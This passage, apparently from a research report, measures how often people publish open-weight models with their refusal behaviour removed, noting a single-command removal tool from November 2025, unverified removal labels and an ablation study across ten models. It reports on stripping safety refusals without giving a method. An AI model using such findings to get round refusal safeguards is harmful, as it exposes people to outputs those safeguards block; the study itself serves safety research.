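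Counts of modified models are good evidence that removing refusal is common, but they depend heavily on how easy removal is and how popular each model is. People produced about 89 original modified models a month until November 2025, when a new tool let them remove refusal with a single command. Over the next four and a half months, they produced about 338 a month. The tool made removal easier for people with little skill, so the jump does not mean that models had become less resistant. 10a Labs suggests that people modify Alibaba's Qwen models so often mainly because so many people use them.

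A label saying that a model's refusal has been removed does not show that the removal worked. The uploader of one modified version of GLM-5.3 says it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Young found public copies with refusal removed for nine of the ten models in the ablation study, but did not test the copies of four of those nine models.

One kind of ablation worked far better on the tenth model, OLMo-2-32B, than on its successor, Olmo-3.1-32B. Yet someone had already published a modified copy of the successor, while Young found no public version of OLMo-2-32B with its refusals removed. The lack of a public modified copy can therefore be misleading about how well a model resists tampering.
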